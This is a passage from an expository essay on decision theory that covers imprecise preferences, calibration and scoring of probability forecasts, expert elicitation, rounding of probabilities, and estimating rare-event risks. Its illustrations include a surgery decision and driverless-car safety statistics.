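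Suppose the surgery patient is sure that pain is worth between 0.85 and 0.95 and disability between 0.50 and 0.70, but can't narrow these ranges, and that her set contains every combination of values within them. Surgery is then worth between 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.875 and 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.905. Surgery is better if pain is worth 0.85, and the drug is better if pain is worth 0.95, so she can't rank them. She can still rank other pairs. An operation with a 95 percent chance of full health and a 5 percent chance of disability is worth at least 0.975, so it beats the drug under every function in her set.

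Being undecided is different from being indifferent. An indifferent patient would choose surgery if it became even slightly safer. Suppose the risk of death falls from 5 percent to 4 percent and the chance of full health rises to 81 percent. Surgery is now worth between 0.885 and 0.915, and the undecided patient still can't rank it against the drug. An interviewer who records "cannot choose" as indifference therefore replaces an interval of values with a single value.

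Defenders of completeness reply that such gaps can leave her worse off. She has no preference between the safer operation and the drug, so she might swap the operation for the drug. She has no preference between the drug and the original operation either, so she might swap again and end up with a strictly worse operation than the one she started with. But she can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. A defender might answer that she would then be acting as if she had one of the utility functions in her set all along. Even if that is true, the adviser cannot tell from her preferences which function it is, and some functions in the set rank surgery above the drug while others rank it below.

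### Choices that change

Psychologists knew long before Aumann that people's comparisons vary from one occasion to the next. Moscati quotes Louis Leon Thurstone, who wrote in 1927 that a person's judgment about two stimuli, such as the brightness of two lights, "is not fixed. It fluctuates". Mosteller and Nogee applied this idea to betting and counted a player as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. Their definition gives an exact point of indifference even to someone whose choices vary. But finding that point requires asking the same question many times, and the patient's interviewer asked each question only once.

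Confusion doesn't seem to be the main cause of the variation. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found that people kept changing their choices when shown the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly. Neither the difficulty of the task nor mental load explained this. Choices varied systematically with conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the extreme outcomes. A standard gamble probably creates such a conflict, because it combines a chance of the best outcome with a chance of the worst.

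### How wide the range is

Some researchers let people report that they are unsure. *On preference imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015) analyses the answers of 79 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each participant compared a gamble, such as a 60 percent chance of £35 and a 40 percent chance of £17, with a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of 50 pence. For each amount, they could say they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. Anyone who was unsure also had to choose an amount at which to switch from the gamble to the money, because the researchers paid participants according to one randomly selected row of the list.

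On average, 87 percent of participants reported a range of uncertainty for a given gamble. The width of the range depended mainly on the gap between the prizes. It averaged £1.00 when the prizes were £18 and £14, and £6.55 when they were £30 and £6, about a quarter of the gap in both cases. When one outcome was nearly certain, the range shrank to about 15 percent of the gap. Participants also differed widely. At least one reported no uncertainty about any gamble, and another's ranges averaged more than £9.

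Participants earned nothing by reporting a range accurately, so some may have reported one just because they were invited to. But wider ranges did predict less consistent choices in the task that affected their pay. Participants valued some gambles twice, and the amount at which they switched changed by about 11 pence more between the two valuations for each extra pound in the width of the range.

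In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva made the range affect payment. Students at the University of California, Irvine, compared an even chance of $20 or nothing with a list of sure amounts. For each amount, they wrote a number from 0 to 10 to set their chance of receiving the gamble instead of the money. A student who follows expected utility should write 0 or 10 for every amount, except perhaps one where she is indifferent, because mixing a better option with a worse one is worse than taking the better one.

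Of the 148 students in the analysis, 79 percent randomized over a range of values in at least one of three such lists. For the even chance of $20, the students who randomized did so, on average, from $5.30 to $11.90. An adviser using certainty equivalence needs a single sum, but the top of these students' average range was more than twice the bottom.

Another list compared gambles with gambles, and students who randomized in that list did so in about half the rows. Removing the sure option, as lottery equivalence does, therefore doesn't eliminate the range over which people randomize.

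The same students also filled in ordinary lists, where they had to choose one option in each row. Among those who had a range for the $20 gamble and switched only once in the ordinary list, 82 percent switched at an amount inside their range. An interviewer who saw only the ordinary list would have recorded a precise value for each of these students. Of the 148 students, 51 switched back and forth in at least one ordinary list, and 45 of these also had ranges. Researchers usually discard back-and-forth answers as errors.

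Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) measure what they call cognitive uncertainty. As Agranov and Ortoleva describe the method, people first complete an ordinary list and then state two bounds between which they are certain their valuation lies. The bounds don't affect payment. Enke and Graeber found sizable ranges, which were related to how people chose both when they knew the probabilities and when they didn't.

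In *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon* (2007), Butler and Loomes measured ranges to explain why people sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Someone with a wide range for a bet can give it a high price without strongly preferring it. But Cubitt and colleagues found little sign that imprecision explains other violations of expected utility, including the kind Allais discovered.

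| Experiment | What counts as the range | Average width, as a share of the gap between the best and worst prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues, one outcome nearly certain | Amounts marked "not sure" | About 15% |
| Cubitt and colleagues, other gambles | Amounts marked "not sure" | Up to about 27% |
| Butler and Loomes, two experiments | Comparisons marked "not sure" | 21% to 28% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, even chance of $20 | Any randomizing | 33% |
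| Agranov and Ortoleva, even chance of $20 | At least a 40% chance of each option | 14% |

The figures for Agranov and Ortoleva include only students who had a range. All the experiments used small sums of money, and the ranges may differ in width when one of the outcomes is death. Still, the gamble closest to the patient's final questions was a 95 percent chance of £22.50. Its average range was £3.99, or 18 percent of the prize, whereas the expected utilities of surgery and the drug differed by only 0.03.

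### Undecided, or something else?

A student who randomizes isn't necessarily undecided. She might have complete preferences and like mixtures, as some alternatives to expected utility allow, or she might be close to indifferent and write down a 5 without much thought. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran a two-part experiment to separate these explanations and found that less than 15 percent of observations were consistent with a real preference for mixtures. The main remaining explanations are noise and uncertainty about one's own preferences.

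Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that noise accounts for most of their results. The students' numbers fell in an orderly way from row to row, and the ranges covered amounts so different in value that the students were unlikely to be nearly indifferent between them. But they also cite a 2020 experiment by Permana, which let people answer that they weren't sure and receive either option with equal chances, and which found little desire to randomize. The measured width of the ranges may therefore depend partly on how researchers let people express their doubts.

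### Constructed or discovered preferences

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, the psychologists who first demonstrated preference reversals, argued that people often construct their preferences as they answer. On this view, the patient may have no utility for moderate pain until the adviser asks about it, and the form of the question helps determine it. The economist Charles Plott argued that people have consistent underlying preferences and discover them through practice. On his view, the patient's first answers would be noisy reports of a utility she already has.

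If Plott is right, practice should narrow the ranges. When Cubitt and colleagues repeated 14 gambles later in the session, the average width changed by only about 0.5 percent. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that most of the desire to randomize persisted after explicit training. Practice also made little difference to the students in Murcia and the volunteers in Lenert's trial.

A defender of Plott could object that these participants practised answering questions without experiencing the outcomes, so they had little chance to learn what they liked. That may be an adequate defence of the hypothesis, but the patient will have the operation at most once and so can't learn from repeated experience of it before deciding.

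The constructed view can also be overstated. If people invented their answers from nothing, the hip replacement patients' repeated valuations of arthritis would hardly have correlated, and the ranges in Nottingham would not have followed the gap between the prizes so closely. A plausible middle position is that people's preferences are definite enough to rule out many values, and the interview influences which of the remaining values they give.

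Comparing methods can't settle the dispute on its own. Conflicting answers could mean that preferences are unstable or that the methods measure different things, and as Holzmeister and Stefan point out, a researcher who concludes one has to assume the other is false.

### Letting people revise their answers

An adviser could try to help the patient by showing her where her answers conflict. Early evidence on this approach was discouraging. In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for the independence axiom, and many continued to violate it.

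Nielsen and Rehbeck reached a more favourable conclusion in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first selected the axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payment as an incentive to select carefully, and then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke an axiom she had selected, the researchers showed her the conflict and let her change her mind. They ran the experiment with 224 people in a laboratory at Ohio State University and a shorter version with 500 people online.

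Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to fit them. In a 2019 version of their paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck reported that a majority did so and concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. This supports Savage's use of the theory to check and correct one's own decisions. But some participants may have endorsed rules too easily. In the tabulated results, 60 percent selected all six axioms, while more than a third also selected at least one of the "control axioms" included for comparison.

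*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this method with one by Humphrey and Kruse, who challenge people about a particular choice they made instead of asking them to endorse abstract rules. According to the paper, both methods involve some "preaching". A participant may change her answer because the argument persuades her, or because she thinks the researcher wants her to.

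Even sincere revision doesn't have to produce a unique utility. Suppose the patient's direct gamble gives pain a utility of 0.92. In the chained gamble, she is indifferent at a 0.70 chance of full health, with disability at 0.60 as before, which gives pain a utility of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. She agrees that this is inconsistent and wants to fix it. Changing any one of her three answers would be enough:

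| Answer she changes | Utility of pain (drug) | Expected utility of surgery | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gamble, from 0.92 to 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | Surgery |
| Chained gamble, from 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | Drug |
| Utility of disability, from 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Drug |

If she is confident about two of the answers, she has good reason to change the third. But if she is unsure about all three, the axioms give her no reason to choose one correction over another. The adviser would then need a decision rule for the whole set of utilities, or would have to recommend whichever treatment followed from the answer she happened to change.

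## Probability judgments checked against what happened

An adviser can check the patient's utility for pain only against her other answers, but can test a surgeon's probabilities more strictly, against patients' outcomes. If the surgeon gives many patients an 80 percent chance of full recovery, about 80 percent of them should recover fully, and the hospital's records will show whether they do. This test is of little use for very rare events because too few of them occur to count.

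### Asking for a probability

The quickest way to elicit a probability is to ask for the number directly. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, describes how doctors and other experts supply the numbers for belief networks, diagrams of linked variables that can require thousands of probabilities. With a direct scale, the expert marks a line from 0 to 100 percent, sometimes with words such as "improbable" and "expected" beside the numbers. This is fast enough for a large network, but people tend to favour the middle of the line.

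Rewording the question can help. The interviewer can ask the surgeon to imagine 100 patients like this one and say how many will recover fully. People who answer this way are more likely to notice when their numbers for all the possible results add up to more than 100. Two cancer specialists in the Netherlands still struggled, because the disease was rare there and they often couldn't picture 100 patients with the same features.

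A *probability wheel* is a disc with a red section, a green section and a spinning pointer. The interviewer asks the surgeon which is more likely, that the patient recovers fully or that the pointer lands on red, and changes the size of the red section until she finds the two equally likely. The red share of the wheel is then her probability. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she wins and loses nothing. But she may realize that she is estimating how much of the wheel is red, and she will find it hard to tell one very thin slice from another.

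An interviewer can also infer a probability from bets. Suppose the surgeon is indifferent between a sure $6,400 and a bet that pays $10,000 if the patient recovers fully and nothing otherwise. If her utility for money is proportional to the amount, her probability of full recovery is 0.64. If her utility is the square root of the amount, her probability is √0.64, or 0.80. The interviewer therefore needs to know her utility for money to infer her probability from this bet.

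Comparing two bets with the same prize, as in Savage's theory, avoids this difficulty because the utilities cancel. Renooij objects that these comparisons are slow and that experts may balk at imagining that they win a holiday if a patient dies.

For a quantity such as the length of a hospital stay, an interviewer usually asks for *quantiles*. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a procedure in which experts typically give three. The surgeon might answer 4, 7 and 15 days for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Those answers mean she sees a 5 percent chance of a stay shorter than 4 days, an even chance of one shorter than 7, and a 90 percent chance of one between 4 and 15.

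### Calibration and the Brier score

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a person calibrated if, in the long run, 80 percent of the statements to which she gives a probability of 80 percent are true, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, a researcher groups her forecasts by probability and works out what share of each group came true. If only 70 percent of her 80 percent forecasts came true, she is overconfident, and if 95 percent did, she is underconfident.

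Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A surgeon who knows that 70 percent of patients recover could tell each of them "70 percent" and be perfectly calibrated, without telling any patient how her case differs from the average. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to each forecast based on the outcome, and it can reward discrimination, the ability to tell such cases apart, as well as calibration.

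The most common rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Some versions count the error for both outcomes, which doubles the score. If the surgeon gives an 80 percent chance of recovery and the patient recovers, the score is (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04. If the patient doesn't recover, it is 0.80² = 0.64.

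A rule is *strictly proper* if a person gets the best expected score only by reporting what she really believes. Suppose the surgeon believes the probability is p but reports q. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on her report, and the second is smallest when q = p. With a belief of 0.80, she expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 0.80, 0.17 if she reports 0.90 and 0.20 if she reports certainty. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would give her a reason to exaggerate, because she would expect a score of 0.32 from reporting 0.80 but only 0.20 from reporting certainty.

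Under the same formula, reporting a probability that is 0.05 away from her belief adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to her average loss. If her beliefs are accurate, rounding them to the nearest ten percentage points adds about 0.0008.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average score into parts. Suppose a surgeon gives ten patients a 90 percent chance of recovery and eight recover, then gives another ten a 60 percent chance and six recover. Her average score is 0.205. Because 70 percent of all the patients recovered, a colleague who said "70 percent" every time would score 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Overconfidence in the first group adds 0.005 to the surgeon's score, and separating the two groups subtracts 0.010, so her score is slightly lower, and therefore better, than that of her perfectly calibrated colleague.

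### Overconfidence in the early studies

Weather forecasters did very well in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed. In rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected from across the country in 1967 and 1968, stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the nearest period and 5 for the furthest. The forecasters had been using probabilities for years and, after each forecast, soon learned whether it had rained.

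Most other people did worse. Forty members of the armed forces at the US Defense Intelligence School chose between two answers to each of 50 general knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They were substantially overconfident. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychology students judged from personality profiles whether men were in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. They were right 70 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 78 percent. Taken together, Oskamp's three groups, which included experienced clinicians, were slightly underconfident about the easy profiles. They were right 87 percent of the time, and their average confidence was 83 percent.

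The largest errors came from quantiles. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard Business School for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2 percent of the time, then explained the results and urged them to widen their ranges. Other researchers varied the participants, the information or the form of the question:

| Participants and task | Misses if calibrated | Actual misses |
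|---|---|---|
| Business students, before training | 2% | 39% |
| The same students, after training | 2% | 23% |
| People shown the history of each quantity | 2% | 42% |
| People who gave quantiles | 2% | 34% |
| People who gave probabilities for set values | 2% | 5% |
| Weather forecasters, two experiments on temperature | 25% | 27% and 21% |

The people who saw each quantity's history could have avoided every miss on 11 of the 14 questions by using the highest and lowest past values as their range.

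The rows for quantiles and for set values come from one experiment, in which separate groups of seven to nine people considered the same 20 quantities. For the population of Canada, for example, one group gave a value that they thought the true figure had only a 1 percent chance of exceeding. Another group gave the probability that the population was above a value the researchers had chosen. The groups were small, but the gap between 34 and 5 percent is very large. Tversky and Kahneman explained such differences by anchoring. People who give a range stay too close to their best guess, while people who give a probability may stay too close to 50 percent. As with utilities, how good people's answers look depends partly on how the question is asked.

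These studies may exaggerate how badly people judge in ordinary life. A researcher with a short list of questions can easily include too many that mislead people, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, and nobody can be calibrated on a set of such questions. One person's calibration is also hard to measure. In simulations by Lichtenstein and colleagues, someone who said 20 percent when she should have said 35, and 80 percent when she should have said 70, had up to an even chance of appearing perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 questions.

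The same researchers updated their review to cover work up to 1980, in a book chapter published in 1982, and the main findings held. Its summary adds that overconfidence grows with the difficulty of the task and that training helps only to a limited extent. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), the benefits of training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

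More recent work gives a reason to keep using quantiles anyway. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, followed 1,147 people through several surveys. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Quantiles were therefore better for identifying who was good at forecasting, although some people gave quantiles in an impossible order, such as a 25th percentile above their median.

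### Expert panels with test questions

If some experts judge uncertainty much better than others, a decision maker could give the better experts more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this called the classical model. Experts give quantiles for the quantities the decision maker cares about and for a set of *calibration questions* from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or will learn them soon, but the experts don't.

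Suppose an expert gives 90 percent ranges for ten calibration questions. If she is calibrated, she should expect one true value to fall outside its range. Colson and Cooke calculate that a calibrated expert would have three or more misses by chance 7 percent of the time, and four or more only 1 percent. Her score for statistical accuracy is a probability of this kind. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the product of the two determines her weight. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy scores vary far more between experts than narrowness scores do, so an expert can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow ranges.

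How an analyst combines experts' answers also matters. If one expert's 90 percent range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both possibilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

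Cooke and colleagues collected 49 panels held since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. Simply averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that of combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times that of combining them with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the error by a factor of only about 1.13. For a single best estimate, most of the improvement came from asking experts about their uncertainty and combining their full distributions.

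To test performance weights fairly, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80 percent of each panel's calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights achieved a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. They were slightly worse on statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.50. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, and it was largest when one expert was good enough to receive all the weight. A panel with ten calibration questions leaves only two for each test, so the result for any single panel is uncertain, but a better score in 42 of 49 panels is very unlikely to be due to chance.

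Cooke and colleagues tested whether the best expert on each panel was just lucky by shuffling the answers randomly among the panel's members. If the experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should have had equally good best experts and equally large differences between members. In fact, the original panels had better best experts and larger differences, and chance is an extremely unlikely explanation for this. The method assumes that an expert who judges the calibration questions well will also judge the client's questions well, which is more plausible the more similar the two sets of questions are.

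### Rounding the forecasts of the Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments on world politics. Volunteers estimated, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won each year. It trained forecasters in probability, put them in teams, and grouped the top 2 percent, the "superforecasters", together. It also weighted forecasters by their record and effort, and adjusted the combined forecast to allow for what the group knew collectively. According to Mellers and colleagues, such methods allowed intelligent lay people to forecast 30 percent more accurately than professional analysts, including some with access to classified information.

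The forecasters were also much better calibrated than the participants in most of the early studies. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, though they were slightly overconfident, most noticeably in their most confident forecasts.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used the tournament to test whether the exact percentages were meaningful. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions and divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into a few categories. They replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. If a forecaster's choice between 72 and 80 percent was arbitrary, replacing either with 79 shouldn't make her less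 accurate on average.

The official scale for US intelligence analysts has seven categories, with narrow ones at both ends for "remote" and "almost certain". Friedman and colleagues compared it with seven, three and two equal categories. The figures below are the average percentage by which the Brier score got worse:

| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Official seven | Seven equal | Three equal | Two equal |
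|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Even the untrained forecasters lost accuracy when their percentages were grouped into two or three categories, so those percentages held more information than "likely" or "unlikely". With seven categories, they lost almost no accuracy. The superforecasters lost much more than the untrained forecasters for every number of categories.

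The largest percentage losses can mislead because superforecasters often had scores close to zero. Suppose one of them gives a 2 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen. Her score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to one of seven equal categories changes it to about 7 percent and raises her score to 0.0051. That is nearly 13 times as high, but the increase is small compared with her average score of 0.093. Across questions, superforecasters' median loss was more modest, at 10.2 percent with seven equal categories and 1.7 percent with the official seven.

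The official scale does better because precision matters most near 0 and 100. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' estimates to seven equal categories, the average loss was 86 percent in the two end categories, 16 percent in the next two, 7 percent in the two after that, and less than 2 percent in the middle one. Superforecasters could tell a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent chance, but it made little difference whether they called an event 47 or 53 percent likely.

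Ordinary forecasters didn't have the same skill at the ends of the scale. Across all participants, rounding the most extreme forecasts made the average score slightly worse but improved the median score by 0.5 percent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, the median improved by 7.5 percent. Many participants were evidently saying 1 or 2 percent when they should have said something closer to 7 percent.

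### Round numbers and answers of 50

The tournament's forecasters could choose any whole percentage, but 49 percent of their forecasts were multiples of 10 and 25 percent were other multiples of 5.

Members of the public also round their probabilities in surveys. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks for the percent chance of events such as living to a certain age. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, inferred how much each person rounds from their answers across many questions. If someone only answers 0, 50 or 100, an answer of 50 could stand for anything from 25 to 75. If someone uses all the multiples of 10, an answer of 30 probably means between 25 and 35. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari later found that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle.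 The best tournament forecasters also gained most from precision near the ends.

An answer of 50 can also mean that the person has no idea. People who answered 50 on the survey were asked whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or whether they were unsure, and many said they were unsure. An adviser who enters 0.50 into an expected utility calculation for such a person is using a number that the person never meant as a probability.

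In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari let people give a range for their chances of developing dementia and needing long-term care. Nearly half had a range in mind rather than a single number. Among those with a single number, almost a third had rounded it. As with utilities, an interviewer who demands one number will usually get one, even from people who have no precise value in mind.

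Rounding could easily change the advice to the surgery patient. A surgeon who rounds to the nearest ten has to call the 5 percent risk of death either 0 or 10 percent. If the chance of full health rises or falls to make up the difference, the expected utility of surgery becomes 0.94 or 0.84 instead of 0.89. With a utility of 0.92 for pain, the patient should have the operation if the risk is rounded to 0 and take the drug if it is rounded to 10 percent.

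### Words and numbers

Many experts would rather not give a number. Mellers and colleagues recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba's chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean better odds than that. The general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand the phrase as "not too good".

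The meaning of phrases like "possible" and "a good chance" varies from reader to reader and from event to event. In one set of studies that Mellers and colleagues cite, the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. People also take "a good chance" of assault to mean a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain.

Organizations often try to solve this by publishing definitions of probability words. NATO's scale, for example, defines "likely" as 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" as 10 to 40 percent. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this scale with 1,202 people. After seeing the scale, participants read a forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians, which expressed the probability as a word, the matching range of numbers, or both. They then estimated the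 probability that the analyst had in mind.

People who saw numbers came closer to the official meaning on all three of the study's measures, distinguished better between high and low probabilities, and were less likely to answer 50. Adding the word to the numbers brought no further benefit. Participants who saw numbers had an advantage, because they could repeat the range in front of them. This is also the practical reason to use numbers, since readers don't have to remember or look up a definition.

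Mandel and Irwin measured only whether people understood the forecast, not whether it was accurate. The tournament results better answer the common objection that numbers give a false impression of precision, because they show that percentages from ordinary volunteers contained information that replacing them with two or three verbal categories would have lost.

### How fine a probability people can support

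Friedman and colleagues also looked for the coarsest scale that each person could use without a detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster, that scale had 11.3 categories, about as many as the multiples of 10 from 0 to 100. For a man of average age and accuracy who wasn't a superforecaster, their simplest model implies between three and four categories. Both figures are conservative estimates, because a small loss is hard to detect in a person who made few forecasts. Even so, most people who state a probability to the nearest percent are probably claiming more precision than they can support.

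An hour of training in probability added about 0.6 of a category, and working in a team added about half of one. Education, numeracy and style of thinking added nothing once the researchers controlled for accuracy. Numeracy is still relevant, because Mellers and colleagues found that more accurate forecasters were also more numerate. But the results suggest that people who forecast well can use a fine scale whatever their background.

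These people volunteered for a forecasting contest, more than half had postgraduate training, and they made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. A surgeon has the advantage of seeing similar cases repeatedly, as weather forecasters do, but she may never record a probability or compare it with the result. Her professional standing doesn't show how finely she can distinguish probabilities. In Cooke's panels, some experts judged uncertainty much better than others.

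To establish with 95 percent confidence that the operations a surgeon calls 80 percent likely to succeed do succeed between 75 and 85 percent of the time, she would need the results of about 250 such forecasts. If she performs 50 of these operations a year, collecting the results would take five years, and they would check only her 80 percent forecasts.

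## What data can establish about rare events

Checking a surgeon's 80 percent forecasts takes about five years of operations. A complication that affects one patient in 10,000 is much harder to study, because a surgeon who performs 50 operations a year would see it about once in 200 years. People tend to judge such small chances poorly, but even a perfect judge would have almost no data.

Small probabilities can still decide what expected utility recommends if the outcome is bad enough. If a billion lives are at stake, a risk of one in a million means 1,000 expected deaths, and a risk of one in a billion means one. In practice, we can't use scoring rules to distinguish these forecasts, because both would have a Brier score of almost zero in a year without a catastrophe.

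### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed n operations without a death. If each operation carries the same risk p, and the results are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that leaves a clean record a 5 percent chance is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

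p ≈ 3/n

If none of n patients has died, 3/n is a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the risk of death. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the risk were any higher, more than 95 percent of series of n patients would include at least one death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients.

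A surgeon who has performed 60 operations without a death can therefore rule out only risks of death above about 5 percent, the risk assumed for the surgery patient. To show that a complication affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, the surgeon would need 30,000 operations without it, which would take 600 years at 50 operations a year.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By June 2026, Waymo alone had logged 271.3 million driverless miles.

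That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more demanding tests, and for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths:

| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
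| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row depends on the number of events needed to estimate a rate to within 20 percent, which is about 96 however rare the events are. Halving the death rate therefore doubles the distance the cars must drive. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, but the company considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths.

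Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the argument also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software. The human benchmark has changed too, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### From a bound to a probability

Expected utility needs a single probability, not an upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's rate, and the observed frequency is zero. Neither figure is a sensible probability that the next patient will have a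 serious reaction.

Bayesian statistics supplies one by combining the data with a *prior*, a description of what the analyst believed beforehand. A convenient kind of prior is equivalent to having already seen a reactions among m patients. After n more patients without a reaction, the probability that the next patient has one is a / (m + n). The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Belief before the 167 patients | Equivalent to | Probability for the next patient |
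|---|---|---|
| Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1 reaction in 2 patients | 0.59% |
| Risks near 0 and 100% are more likely than others | 0.5 reactions in 1 patient | 0.30% |
| The average risk is 0.15%, and it is 95% likely to be below 0.75% | 0.042 reactions in 28 patients | 0.022% |

The first two priors add a lot of information here, since both treat a risk above 50 percent as being as likely as one below it. Statisticians often use them because they are supposed to add none. If the two agents are otherwise equally good, a doctor should keep using the old one under either of these priors and switch under the third. The third prior is the most realistic, but it almost determines the advice before any data are collected. It starts from the old agent's risk, so a single patient without a reaction would have been enough to favour the new agent.

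Using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire by making a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the doctors had used the rule-of-three bound as the false positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 percent. With the rate that Winkler and colleagues thought best supported, one in 14,000, the chance was about 5 percent.

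### Fat tails

The size of a disaster can be as uncertain as its frequency. Most epidemics kill few people and a handful kill millions, so the average depends on the handful. The Pareto distribution is a standard model of such fat tails. If m is the smallest possible size, the probability that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare, and a lower α means a fatter tail. The average size is α/(α − 1) times the minimum if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With sizes expressed as multiples of the minimum, a small change in α has these effects:

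| | α = 1.3 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Size that 10% of events exceed | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Size that 1% of events exceed | 35 | 66 |
| Average | 4.3 | 11 |
| Share of the average due to the largest 1% | 35% | 66% |

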